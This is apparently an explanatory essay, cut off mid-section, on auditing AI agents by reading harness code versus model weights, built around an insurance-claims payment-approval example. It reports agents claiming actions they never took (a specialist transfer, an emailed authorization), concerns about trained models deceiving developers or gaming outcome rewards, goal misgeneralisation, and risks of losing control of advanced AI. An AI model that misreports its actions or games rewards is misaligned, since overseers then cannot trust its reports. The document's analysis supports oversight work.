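# Reading Model Weights and Reviewing Harness Code as Ways to Audit AI Agents

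## What an agent is made of and what an audit must establish

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Agents search files, run programs, answer customers and send payments, and people check some of the steps or none. Each agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is everything around the model: ordinary code, the prompts it sends, and configuration files. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the definition "Agent = Model + Harness". Other writers call the harness a scaffold.

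Auditing an agent means checking claims about its behaviour against evidence, usually for someone who did not build it, such as a regulator or a customer. An auditor with access to the harness can read its code as any programmer would. The model is a file of billions of numbers, so auditors study it with special tools or run it and examine its output. The right approach depends on where a behaviour comes from, which is changing. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes models that absorb functions engineers once wrote into the harness.

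### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only generates text (Microsoft, 2026). An agent's harness turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools (each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or parts of words. The model then produces new tokens, which the software converts back into text.

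The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, and the model returns a short structured record that names the tool `shell` and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The file isn't opened until the harness parses the record and runs the command. The harness then appends the request and the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

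Many harnesses follow this plan. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven are built mainly around a simple loop of this kind. The rest range from a fixed ten-stage pipeline to a tree search over candidate solutions. Rombaut could tie each finding to a file and a line number, but had to leave out Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without source code.

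The harness affects results even when the model stays the same. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one harness on coding tasks. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened older tool results and reacted when work stalled, and their success rates differed. An audit finding about a model in one harness may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

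Two sets of numbers matter inside the model, its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds and stay the same from run to run until someone trains the model again. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from its weights while it processes a particular input. The same weights produce one set of activations for a $900 insurance claim and another for a $14,000 claim, and these are lost afterwards unless someone has arranged to record them. Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, so two runs from one prompt can end differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of single attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time.

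A trace is the record of one run, made up of the prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. It does not prove what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a run with "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Not every part of a trace is readable, either. According to Bolin, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a plain summary plus an encrypted block, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the earlier items with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item.

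### One rule in three forms

Suppose an insurance company's agent handles claims from first report to payment, and the company requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. The figure is realistic. California Courts' *Settlement Authority Request* (2023), a form for workers' compensation claims, allows the claims administrator to settle for up to $10,000 without going to a higher level. *Approve commercial vehicle cash settlement* (2024), from the Canadian public insurer ICBC, requires an operations manager's authorization above the same amount.

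Researchers have built agents of this sort. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) implemented an insurance-claims procedure with 55 steps and six decision points in three ways: in harness code that leads the model from step to step, in a prompt that describes the full procedure, and in the model's weights, through training. The $10,000 limit is not from their study, but it can take the same three forms.

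As code, it is an enforced rule, a limit that the harness applies whatever the model outputs. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, shows how a developer can attach to any tool a function that inspects a call before the call runs. For the insurer, the function might look like this:

```
const payClaim = tool({
  name: "pay_claim",
  parameters: z.object({ claimId: z.string(), amount: z.number() }),
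  needsApproval: async (_context, { amount }) => amount > 10000,
  execute: async ({ claimId, amount }) => { /* send the payment */ },
});
```

The line that begins with `needsApproval` is the whole rule. If the model requests a payment of $14,000, the harness records a pending approval and pauses the run without sending the payment. It continues only after the company's software relays a person's decision. An auditor can read that line and then search the rest of the harness for other ways to move money, which is necessary because a check covers only the tool it is attached to. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that checks on an agent's overall input and output do not run everywhere, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

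The company could instead leave the payment tool unchecked and put a sentence in the prompt: "Before you pay any claim above $10,000, ask a supervisor for approval and wait for the answer." The model may or may not follow this instruction. Prompts are part of the harness, so the auditor can read the instruction as easily as the code, but can't tell from the text how the model will respond. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, which says that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness's permission rules determine what it can do. Traces help here, but an agent may write about an approval it never got. In one conversation printed by Dennis and colleagues, the agent said it was transferring an upset claimant to a senior specialist, though no system existed to make the transfer.

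The last possibility is a trained disposition, a tendency that is in the weights but not written down anywhere in the running system. The developer produces it by training the model on many example conversations in which the agent stops and asks before a large payment. Dennis and colleagues generated 3,000 synthetic conversations from their insurance procedure and used 2,700 of them to adjust all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model. At run time, their trained models got only a minimal prompt, which in a related travel experiment was "You are a helpful travel booking assistant".

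An auditor who opened the insurer's harness in this form would find the loop, the payment tool and a sentence of that kind. The auditor could also open the weights, but none of the eight billion numbers is labeled "approval limit". The developer may have kept the flowchart and the training conversations, which are readable but show only what the developer meant to teach. To find out what the model learned, the auditor needs black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect and change the weights and activations.

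Working agents mix these forms, and the code does not always make clear which one is in use. In the version that Dennis and colleagues ran from harness code, the harness advanced the conversation but called a model to choose the branch at each of the six decision points. If the insurer's harness compares an amount with 10,000, the code alone determines the result. But if it asks a model "is this payment unusually large?", the result depends on the model's weights, even though the rule appears in the code.

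### What an audit must establish

Much of the published work on auditing agents deals with past actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions about any such action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a checkable claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

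The insurer might claim, for instance, that a person approved each March payment above $10,000 before the money left. To check this, an auditor needs the policy in force in March, the payment system's own list of payments, and the approval log. The log has to be complete for the month, because otherwise a missing approval could be a gap in the log rather than a violation.

A check of this kind settles what happened in March. Someone who has to decide whether the agent may go on running in April needs to know about the agent itself, and has three questions to answer:

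- What governs the agent's actions?
- Will that hold in cases nobody has seen yet?
- What did a new version change?

An auditor cannot tell from past behaviour alone what governs an agent. Suppose that in five hundred traces, the agent asked for approval before every large payment. An enforced rule, an instruction or a trained disposition would explain this equally well. The traces would also look the same if the model had learned to ask for approval whenever a claim involves an injury, and all the large payments in that period happened to be for injury claims.

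These possibilities can lead to different results in unseen cases, such as when a claimant writes that the supervisor has already agreed or a repair shop splits one bill into two. If the rule is enforced in code, an auditor can determine the results by reading it. The comparison applies to every call of `pay_claim`, whatever the claimant wrote. Two payments of $6,000 would each go through. A payment of 9,500 pounds sterling would also go through, because the code compares numbers and ignores currencies.

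The usual evidence for an instruction or a disposition is a set of trials. Say a tester submits 200 claims above the limit and the agent asks for approval every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^200, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 1.5 percent. The result is therefore compatible with about one unapproved payment in every 67 claims above the limit. Even this bound assumes that future claims resemble the ones in the test.

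An audit must also establish what changed between versions. If the insurer raises the limit to $15,000, comparing the old and new code shows one changed number. Comparing the prompts shows one changed sentence, although switching to a newer model could change how the agent responds to sentences that stayed the same. For the trained version, Dennis and colleagues retrain from scratch when the procedure changes, and their method adjusts all the weights. Comparing the two weight files would show differences throughout, without indicating which ones concern the limit or whether anything else changed. Developers commonly run regression tests, which Anthropic describes as checking whether the agent still handles the tasks it used to handle, but these cover only the tasks in the test set.

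How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the auditing of leading AI developers as verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and notes that most outside assessments today rely on publicly available information and products. An outsider who can reach the insurer's agent only through the company's website can do little more than run black-box tests.

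### Maturity, coverage and scalability

Reading code, testing behaviour and inspecting activations are different kinds of work, and comparing them takes some common measures.

A method's maturity is how well people know its error rates, meaning how often it misses a real problem and how often it reports one that does not exist. A method can be old or popular without being mature. For example, a common way to grade an agent's conversations is to have another language model score them. Dennis and colleagues did this with two different judges, on a scale of 1 to 5. For task success on insurance claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the trained-in and harness-run versions almost equally, at 4.47 and 4.42, while GPT-4.1 scored the harness-run version clearly higher, at 4.64 against 4.16. Without knowing how often each judge errs, a reader has no good way to choose between the two results.

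Coverage is the share of an agent's possible behaviour about which an audit method can yield any finding. The insurance procedure allows 2,381 distinct routes from start to finish, not counting loops. Dennis and colleagues evaluated each version on 200 conversations, which can follow at most 200 of those routes, or about 8 percent. The share of possible behaviour covered is smaller still, because each route can involve many combinations of amounts, documents and claimants. A method can also have full coverage without being mature, as when a tool returns a score for every possible input but nobody knows how often the score is wrong.

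Scalability is how the time and money a method requires grow as models and harnesses get larger and new versions come out faster. Larger harnesses take longer to review because each tool adds a path to follow, and the harnesses Rombaut studied gave their models between zero and 37 tools. Models can also be updated quickly. Dennis and colleagues estimate that generating new conversations, retraining the model and spot-checking it on 50 scenarios takes 30 to 50 minutes in total on eight high-end processors. An audit that takes a specialist two weeks could keep up with an insurer that retrains its model once a year, but if the insurer retrained every night, the audited model would be replaced before the specialist finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* also points out that audits cost more at higher levels of assurance.

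## How logic moves from the harness into the weights

McAteer describes the change as a cycle in which developers train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do something that code or prompt text used to handle, and engineers then delete that code or text. The next round starts from whatever the model still can't do. McAteer's history begins with ReAct, a technique from October 2022 that spelled out a loop of reasoning, acting and observing in the prompt, because prompting was then the only way to get a model to reason in steps. The recent examples come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies' own pages confirm them, though in places they support a narrower conclusion than McAteer draws.

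### Training inside the harness

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. To train a coding agent this way, a developer gives the model a task in a working harness, collects several attempts and scores each one, for example by running the project's tests. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe several such algorithms. One of them, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

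advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's own score. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass the tests, each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes everything the model did in the passing attempts more likely, including habits that nobody asked for. If both passing attempts reread a file before editing it, the model becomes more likely to reread files, but this change doesn't appear in any code or prompt.

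OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind Codex at its launch, with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* and a safety document of May 16, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) both describe real coding tasks "in a variety of environments" and a model that reruns tests until they pass. McAteer takes this to mean that reinforcement learning has moved inside the harness, but the wording leaves open whether the Codex harness itself was one of the environments. The link between training and the harness is clearer for a later model. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) says that model's training included tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the command-line version of Codex, and that the company recommends it only for coding work in Codex or something similar.

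GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also took over a specific harness function, choosing what to keep when a long run exceeds the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An engineer can write a rule for this, such as "drop tool results more than 50 steps old", and an auditor can read the rule. OpenAI calls GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction, which means pruning the history while preserving the most important parts. Codex still swaps the long history for the short one, but the judgment about what is important now comes from training. If the insurer's agent worked this way, a compacted history might leave out a supervisor's refusal of a payment. The agent might then request the payment again, and no rule in the harness would explain why the refusal had disappeared.

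Developers can also train a model directly on traces, which are records of what an agent did in its harness. They keep the good runs and fine-tune the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller, chosen set of examples so that it produces the same steps. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* summarizes this as "The Harness is the Dataset" and argues that a company's advantage now lies in the traces its harness captures, including those where the agent stopped following instructions late in a task.

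Such training can tie a model to one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models fine-tuned on one harness's traces lose up to 29 points in another, while the untuned models vary far less. The fine-tuned weights evidently hold something about the original harness's tools and formats. An auditor who tests such a model in a different harness, perhaps because the original is proprietary, could get a badly misleading result.

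### Deleting what the model no longer needs

Claude Code's system prompt, the general instructions that its harness sends before the user's request, has shrunk at least twice. Anthropic released version 2.0 with a new model in September 2025, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the text visible at run time before and after the release. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. Some stopgap instructions seem to have moved into the model, though this is an outsider's inference from their absence.

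The second cut was much larger. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt instructed the model to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. The new prompt includes the instruction "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and asks the model to match that code's comments, naming and idiom. An auditor could check the old rule by counting comment lines. Under the new rule, the result depends on how the model interprets the surrounding style, so the weights now contain much of the rule's content.

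Not all of the missing 80 percent ended up in the weights. Anthropic moved its guidance on verification and code review into "skills", separate instruction files that the model loads when they are relevant, and put directions for using tools in the tools' own descriptions. An auditor can still read that text in the harness. The company also found that its instructions sometimes contradicted one another, and it deleted some that were repetitive. The 80 percent is therefore an upper limit on what the models absorbed, and the true share may be much lower.

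The evidence that nothing was lost is also fairly narrow. Anthropic says the early prompts gave strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. Scores on coding tasks can hold steady while a rare and serious failure becomes somewhat more common, so an auditor would want separate tests for the cases the removed instructions addressed.

Other companies have cut their harnesses too. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* reports that Vercel, a web hosting company, removed 80 percent of its agent's tools and got faster responses in fewer steps, and that the agent company Manus rebuilt its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions. It predicts that each new model will make some existing logic unnecessary, so it advises developers to "Build to Delete".

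### A flowchart trained into a small model

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about what harness logic their models absorbed or how well. By contrast, Dennis and colleagues report moving an entire procedure from harness code into weights and measuring the result. They call the process compiling and its product a "subterranean agent".

Dennis and colleagues start with a flowchart of the procedure. Software picks a path through it, along with details such as the type of claim and the customer's temperament, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a conversation that follows the path turn by turn. They then fine-tune a small model on thousands of these conversations. The steps aren't labeled, so the model has to learn the procedure from the dialogue itself. At run time, the customer talks directly to the trained model, without the flowchart.

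They did this for three procedures. Travel booking has 14 steps and 86 possible routes (not counting loops), and they trained it into a model with three billion parameters, or weights. Support for Zoom, the video-call program, also has 14 steps, with 60 routes, but it requires knowledge of the product's menus and error codes. The insurance procedure has 55 steps and 2,381 routes. For Zoom and insurance, they used an eight-billion-parameter model.

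The main comparison was with an orchestrator, harness code that leads a model through a procedure step by step. Dennis and colleagues built it with LangGraph, a popular framework, and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they estimated to be about 70 times the size of the smaller trained model. They also tested Claude with the whole flowchart in its prompt. For travel only, they tested an orchestrator with the same three-billion-parameter model without the special training. Each version handled 200 test scenarios per procedure, with Claude playing the customer. A second copy of Claude graded the conversations from 1 to 5, and a task-success grade of 3 or lower counted as a failure.

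| Procedure | Version | Task success | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Trained 3B model | 4.11 | 5.5% |
| Travel | Same 3B model with orchestrator | 3.93 | 4.5% |
| Travel | Claude with LangGraph orchestrator | 4.17 | 24.0% |
| Travel | Claude with flowchart in prompt | 4.53 | not given |
| Zoom support | Trained 8B model | 4.50 | 11.0% |
| Zoom support | Claude with LangGraph orchestrator | 4.62 | 9.0% |
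| Zoom support | Claude with flowchart in prompt | 4.92 | not given |
| Insurance | Trained 8B model | 4.47 | 9.0% |
| Insurance | Claude with LangGraph orchestrator | 4.42 | 17.0% |
| Insurance | Claude with flowchart in prompt | 4.78 | not given |

On insurance, the trained model also did better than the LangGraph version at handling surprises (4.81 against 4.38) and sounding natural (4.92 against 4.58). The two were about equal at using the customer's information correctly (4.40 against 4.45). Across the five grades, the trained model reached 92 to 98 percent of Claude's scores with the flowchart in its prompt, although it was small enough to run on one graphics processor and had learned the fairly long procedure from examples.

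Dennis and colleagues attribute the 24 percent failure rate on travel to routing errors, where the orchestrator chooses the wrong branch at a decision point. But the small model with an orchestrator also had routing at every turn, and it failed in only 9 of 200 conversations (4.5 percent), against 11 for the trained version, a difference well within chance. So the travel result gives no reason to think that orchestration itself causes failures or that training the procedure into the model prevents them. Something about the pairing of LangGraph and Claude went wrong, and the experiment doesn't isolate what. The insurance comparison, 9 percent against 17, has no version with the small model and an orchestrator, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effects of changing the model and harness.

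The choice of judge affects the results for the other procedures as well as insurance. Claude wrote the training conversations, played the customers, powered the rival versions and graded everything. As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored the LangGraph version higher on task success in all three procedures, including travel (4.69 against 4.34), where the failure rates had looked worst for it.

The savings are easier to establish. Per conversation, the trained models cost 128 times less than Claude with the flowchart in its prompt on travel, 296 times less on Zoom support and 462 times less on insurance. Most of the difference is a factor of about 65 from running a small model on rented hardware instead of paying Anthropic's prices, and an orchestrated small model would save that too. The remaining factor of two to seven comes from shorter prompts, since the trained model doesn't need to be sent the procedure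 at every turn. This saving grows with the length of the procedure, so companies have the most reason to train in their longest procedures. Generating the data and training the model cost $50 to $80 in total, which a company would recover after several hundred conversations.

Few companies had started training procedures into model weights when Dennis and colleagues wrote. They counted about 3,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of developers' interest) for the research projects that do this, compared with more than 290,000 for the major orchestration frameworks.

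### What the auditor has before and after

Dennis and colleagues write that the trained model has zero routing failures "by construction". This is true only in the sense that it has no router. The model still has to choose at each turn whether to ask for another document, assess coverage or make an offer, and it can choose wrongly. A wrong choice at a decision point counts as a routing failure in the orchestrated version, but as a bad reply in the trained version, where it is included in the 9 percent failure rate. Dennis and colleagues don't break down the 18 failed insurance conversations by cause, so the number of wrong choices is unknown.

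They define a procedure as a graph *F* = (*N*, *E*, *n*₀, *T*), where *N* is the set of steps, *E* the set of allowed moves between steps, *n*₀ the starting step and *T* the set of possible endings. In the LangGraph version, the harness keeps track of the current step and makes only moves in *E*. At a decision point, a model picks the move and may pick badly, but it can pick only from the allowed moves. An auditor can therefore rule out certain sequences by reading the graph. For example, if every path to "settlement offer" runs through "coverage review", the harness can't reach the offer step before the review step. This guarantees only the order of steps, so the model could still write something that sounds like an offer during an earlier step.

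After training, *F* exists only as a specification. The running system stores no current step and no list of allowed moves, and nothing in it would stop the model from making an offer before reviewing coverage. The model follows the procedure "through learned statistical regularities rather than explicit instruction", as Dennis and colleagues put it. To check a conversation against the flowchart, an auditor first has to label each turn with the step it belongs to, by hand or with another model, and this labeling introduces its own errors.

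The developer can still hand over the training conversations, but these may not cover everything the developer meant to teach. If each of the 2,700 insurance training conversations followed a route drawn at random with equal probability, about 32 percent of the 2,381 routes would never have appeared in training. The model may handle those routes well by combining pieces of others, but the training data can't show that it does. Dennis and colleagues also chose the final weights by how well they predicted the text of reserved conversations, which rewards a model for sounding like the examples in general. A model could score well and still get one rarely used limit wrong.

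They argue that the trained model leaves a clearer audit trail because it usually asks one question per turn, while the orchestrator tends to ask several at once. Such transcripts are probably easier to read, but they still don't record which branch the model took or why. An orchestrator's log can include both the step and the classifier's choice.

Even a clear transcript can mislead the people who grade it. In an insurance conversation published by Dennis and colleagues, the trained model promises to email a rental-car authorization within the hour. The setup includes only a customer and a model, with no way to send email, yet the judge gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for task success. The orchestrated agent got a 3 after announcing the transfer to a senior specialist, which was also fictitious.

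Claude with the flowchart in its prompt scored highest on all three procedures. An auditor can read the procedure in that prompt, but still has to test whether the model follows it. This evidence suggests that companies train the procedure into the weights instead because of cost and confidentiality. Dennis and colleagues count it as a benefit of training that a company no longer has to send its procedure to an outside model provider with every request. This also means that an outside auditor who collects the traces won't find the procedure in them.

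### Why harnesses have not disappeared

If models were steadily absorbing their harnesses, the choice of harness should matter less over time. McAteer acknowledges that it still matters a great deal, citing a spread of 23.8 points between harnesses running the same model. However, that figure, from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), is the difference between averages over eight models. *Harness-Bench* tested each model with six harnesses on 106 office, coding and data tasks. The best harness, NanoBot, averaged 76.2 and the worst, OpenClaw, 52.4. The differences between harnesses were smaller for stronger models.

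Liu and Han doubt that most such comparisons mean much, because ten runs of one unchanged agent on a standard coding benchmark can differ by up to 6 points, so a gap between two single runs may be noise. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every harness, including one that gives the model only a command line. Results were similar in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organize scattered information, where the average effect of each harness was under one point, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.

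Noise can't explain the gap Yao and colleagues found, because each of their averages rests on 848 runs. But they ran every harness close to its default settings, and some may have suited the benchmark poorly. Liu and Han mention another study in which one harness's score rose from 19.1 to 73.4 percent after a better adapter connected it to the test. Most likely, a poorly fitted harness can still ruin a good model's results, while strong models do about equally well in any of several mature harnesses. McAteer's account broadly predicts this for performance.

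The exceptions tend to come from small details. One model did 8 to 9 points worse in the OpenCode harness than in the other two, and Liu and Han connect this with OpenCode's failure to continue replies that hit a length limit. Another model did 14 points better in OpenCode than in the simplest harness. No one could have predicted either effect from tests of a different model.

A harness can also matter in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. Yao and colleagues expect stronger models to need less step-by-step guidance, but argue that these models will still depend on the harness for saved state, readable traces, independent checks of results and limits on permissions. McAteer agrees about permissions, writing that "a model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved" them.

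Meanwhile, other researchers are using models to write more harness code. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model's weights frozen and has a coding agent search for a better harness. The agent reads the code, scores and traces of all earlier candidates, then proposes and tests new ones. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 percent in the resulting harness and 58.0 percent in Claude Code. In a separate experiment on olympiad-level mathematics, one discovered harness raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points, and four of those models were not used in the search.

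The logic in this case ends up in a Python file that anyone can read. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for searching and testing, which can favor solutions that work only on those tasks, so they inspected the winning code and searched it automatically for text copied from the tasks. They note that hard-coded answers are visible in code in a way that the equivalent in weights is not. Reviewers can therefore examine how the method improved an agent, but they have to review code that no person wrote and that a new search can replace within hours.

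*SIA* combines the two approaches. After each round, a supervising model looks at the traces and either rewrites the harness or trains the working model's weights. On a test of identifying the correct criminal charge in Chinese court cases, harness changes raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 percent, and weight training then raised it to 70.1 percent. On a task of writing fast code for graphics processors, harness changes reduced the running time to 12,483 microseconds, and weight training reduced it to 1,017.

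These results suggest that some improvements are hard to get from the harness alone, at least with this supervising model. They don't show how much training would have achieved without the harness changes, because Hebbar and colleagues always trained the weights after progress on the harness had stalled and report no version with training only. The two kinds of change also look quite different to a reviewer. The harness gained parsers, error handling and a re-ranking step, all in code. Training changed what the model tended to write, and that tendency is in the weights, though its effects are readable in the model's output. In a task on cleaning up genetic data, for example, the trained model began adding two lines that round its estimates to whole, non-negative numbers. This makes sense for counts of molecules, and no version of the harness had included it.

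Hebbar and colleagues warn that in this arrangement the harness and the weights both adapt to the same automatic score, and each adapts to a version of the other that will soon change. The pair can score well but be fragile if anyone changes either part. An auditor would have to examine the harness and weights together, in the exact versions that run together. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) has no separate supervisor. Instead, a single eight-billion-parameter model learns both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. On one text-classification task, it performs about as well as the harnesses that Meta-Harness found. Training therefore also shapes the code that an auditor would read, because the trained model writes it.

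## The case that moving logic into weights is a net loss

The argument against moving logic into weights predates most of the shift. In 2023, when agents such as AutoGPT rarely finished a long task, several researchers argued that engineers should build an agent's decision-making out of readable text and code, and leave as little of it as possible to training. They mainly worried about losing control of very capable AI, but their argument also applies to ordinary audits because it depends on what an overseer can read.

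### Where an agent's goals come from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on risks from AI, observes that a language model trained only to predict text is not much of an agent. Cotton-Barratt sees three possible sources of agency when a system built on a language model pursues a goal over many steps. The model may be imitating an agent described in its training text. Training may have selected for agency, since rewarding a model for completing tasks tends to make it good at pursuing goals. Or engineers may have built the agency into the harness, with code that gives the model a goal, prompts it for a plan and turns each part of the plan into another prompt.

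Cotton-Barratt considers imitation a minor concern and is more alarmed by agency that comes from training, because by default nobody would know which goals the training had selected. An agent built through its harness plans in ordinary language that people can read, and its goal is written as text that people can change. If the insurer's harness contained the line "settle valid claims within ten days", an auditor could read the goal and the company could soften it by editing the line. If the insurer had instead trained its agent to settle claims quickly, there would be no such line to read or edit.

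Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this transparency is limited, because people can read what the system writes but not the computation inside the model that produces each piece of writing. The hope is that this computation is too brief and local to contain much of an agenda.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, reached a similar view by thinking about how AI systems fail. He has in mind agents made of parts that each solve a task a person can understand, joined by interfaces a person can read. At each step, the model proposes something that a human who understood the goal would approve of. Nobody has to give the system a numerical target that it could game. By contrast, an insurer that rewarded its agent for closing claims quickly might end up with one that talks claimants out of appealing.

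Christiano adds that a good harness lets a weaker model perform as well as a stronger one, and that the risk of a model learning to deceive its developers grows with the complexity of whatever they train end to end, meaning toward a final result without specifying the steps. By this argument, if two agents can do the same work, the one that relies more on its harness and less on a large model is safer.

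The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the case by comparing two kinds of agent. The first kind is found in Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023, where each character is an agent with a text file of observations. The harness picks out the important entries, prompts GPT-3.5 for a plan for the next day and writes the plan into the same file. When one character, Sam Moore, sets out to run in a local election, that goal is a sentence in the file. The second kind is an agent that learned by reinforcement to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when researchers moved the agent to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys. An agent with the written goal "open the chests" has no reason to keep collecting keys.

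They also estimate how much language agents would reduce the risk, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which imply a chance of about 10 percent that humanity loses control of advanced AI with catastrophic results. Multiplying his figures by reductions they chose themselves, they arrive at 1.9 percent if language agents help modestly and 0.05 percent if the agents help a lot. The results therefore reflect how strongly they believed the argument and add no evidence for it.

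### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but their claims fit together as follows.

1. An agent whose agency comes from its harness keeps its goals, plans and intermediate results in text or code that people can read and change. (True by design. An auditor can confirm it by reading the harness.)
2. That text governs what the agent does and leaves out nothing important. (Empirical.)
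3. When training puts the same functions into the weights, people can read and change them less well. (Empirical, and dependent on how good interpretability tools are.)
4. The move brings overseers no gain large enough to make up for this. (Partly empirical, partly a judgment about which risks matter.)
5. So, at a given level of capability, moving logic from the harness into the weights is a net loss for oversight.

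To act on the conclusion, a developer must also believe that readable agents perform well enough for people to keep using them, which is an empirical claim.

The premise about compensating gains is weaker than it looks, because two of the argument's own sources partly disagree with it. Cotton-Barratt thinks fine-tuning is a good way to instill honesty, and objects only to training that aims at effectiveness in large, open-ended tasks. Christiano, who is often cited against absorption, went further and recommended it in the discussion under the 2023 post. Christiano favored using written reasoning and decomposition to get good results and then training the model to produce those results directly, because agents that never took this step would probably lose out to ones that did.

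Christiano focuses on how training scores the model. If training teaches the model to copy good steps, or rates each step as a person would, human judgment still shapes the whole process. If it rewards only the final outcome, the model can reach that outcome in ways nobody would have approved. By this standard, the insurance agent that Dennis and colleagues trained on example conversations is fairly benign. A coding agent that learns from whether its tests pass is more worrying, even if the same amount of logic has moved into each agent's weights.

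### A harness that logs a change of rule

The 2023 argument is mostly about agents in general, but a more recent experiment gives a concrete example of something a harness can record and a model alone does not. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle from developmental psychology in which a machine lights up when the right objects are on it. The agent places and removes objects, then must say which ones matter and whether the machine needs all of them or any one of them. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after the machine has lit up a set number of times.

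The study compared three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had only a description of the task. Another had a harness that led it through four stages, from testing single objects to verifying an answer. The third had the same stages plus monitors, including one that checks for a changed rule. For this check, from the tenth step on, the harness sends the last five messages and a summary to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a question about whether the agent has found a rule that worked consistently and then stopped working. Haiku returns a score from 0 to 10. If the score is 6 or higher, the harness logs the event, adds a stage for investigating the change and notifies the agent.

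In the hardest test, each agent played 50 episodes. Among the episodes where the agent saw evidence from after the rule change, the bare model found the new rule in 73.3 percent, the staged version in 93.9 percent and the version with monitors in 95.3 percent. The monitors helped mainly by making the agent less likely to answer just after the rule had changed, before any new evidence came in. This happened in 28 percent of the staged agent's episodes without monitors and 6 percent with them.

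For an auditor, the log matters more than the score. When the bare model adapts, its trace doesn't show when the change happened. The model may move gradually toward the right answer over several steps, for reasons that are hard to reconstruct. The monitored agent's log has a single entry recording the step, the score and the change to the harness that followed. Alderete and colleagues imagine a clinical agent that can report that its monitor detected a contradiction at step 34 and triggered a reassessment of the protocol. An insurer would find a similar entry useful in a dispute over when its agent stopped treating a claim as routine.

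Their claims for the monitor go somewhat too far. They call its firing necessary for adapting to the new rule, but the bare model adapted in 22 of 30 cases without a monitor, so it is necessary only within their design. They also report 100 percent sensitivity, but they calculate it only over episodes that ended in a correct answer, so it is unclear how often the monitor misses a change and the agent then fails. The score comes from a second model, Haiku, so the log records that Haiku gave an 8, but the reasons are in its weights. All four authors work at a company, Amigo AI, and they tested one family of models on one synthetic puzzle.

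Even so, the experiment shows on a small scale how developers can reduce oversight without intending to. The agent costs 30 to 50 percent more to run with the monitor than without it, mostly because of the calls to Haiku. Once a stronger model detects rule changes unaided, a developer has good reason to delete the monitor, which also removes the log entry.

### Whether readable agents can compete

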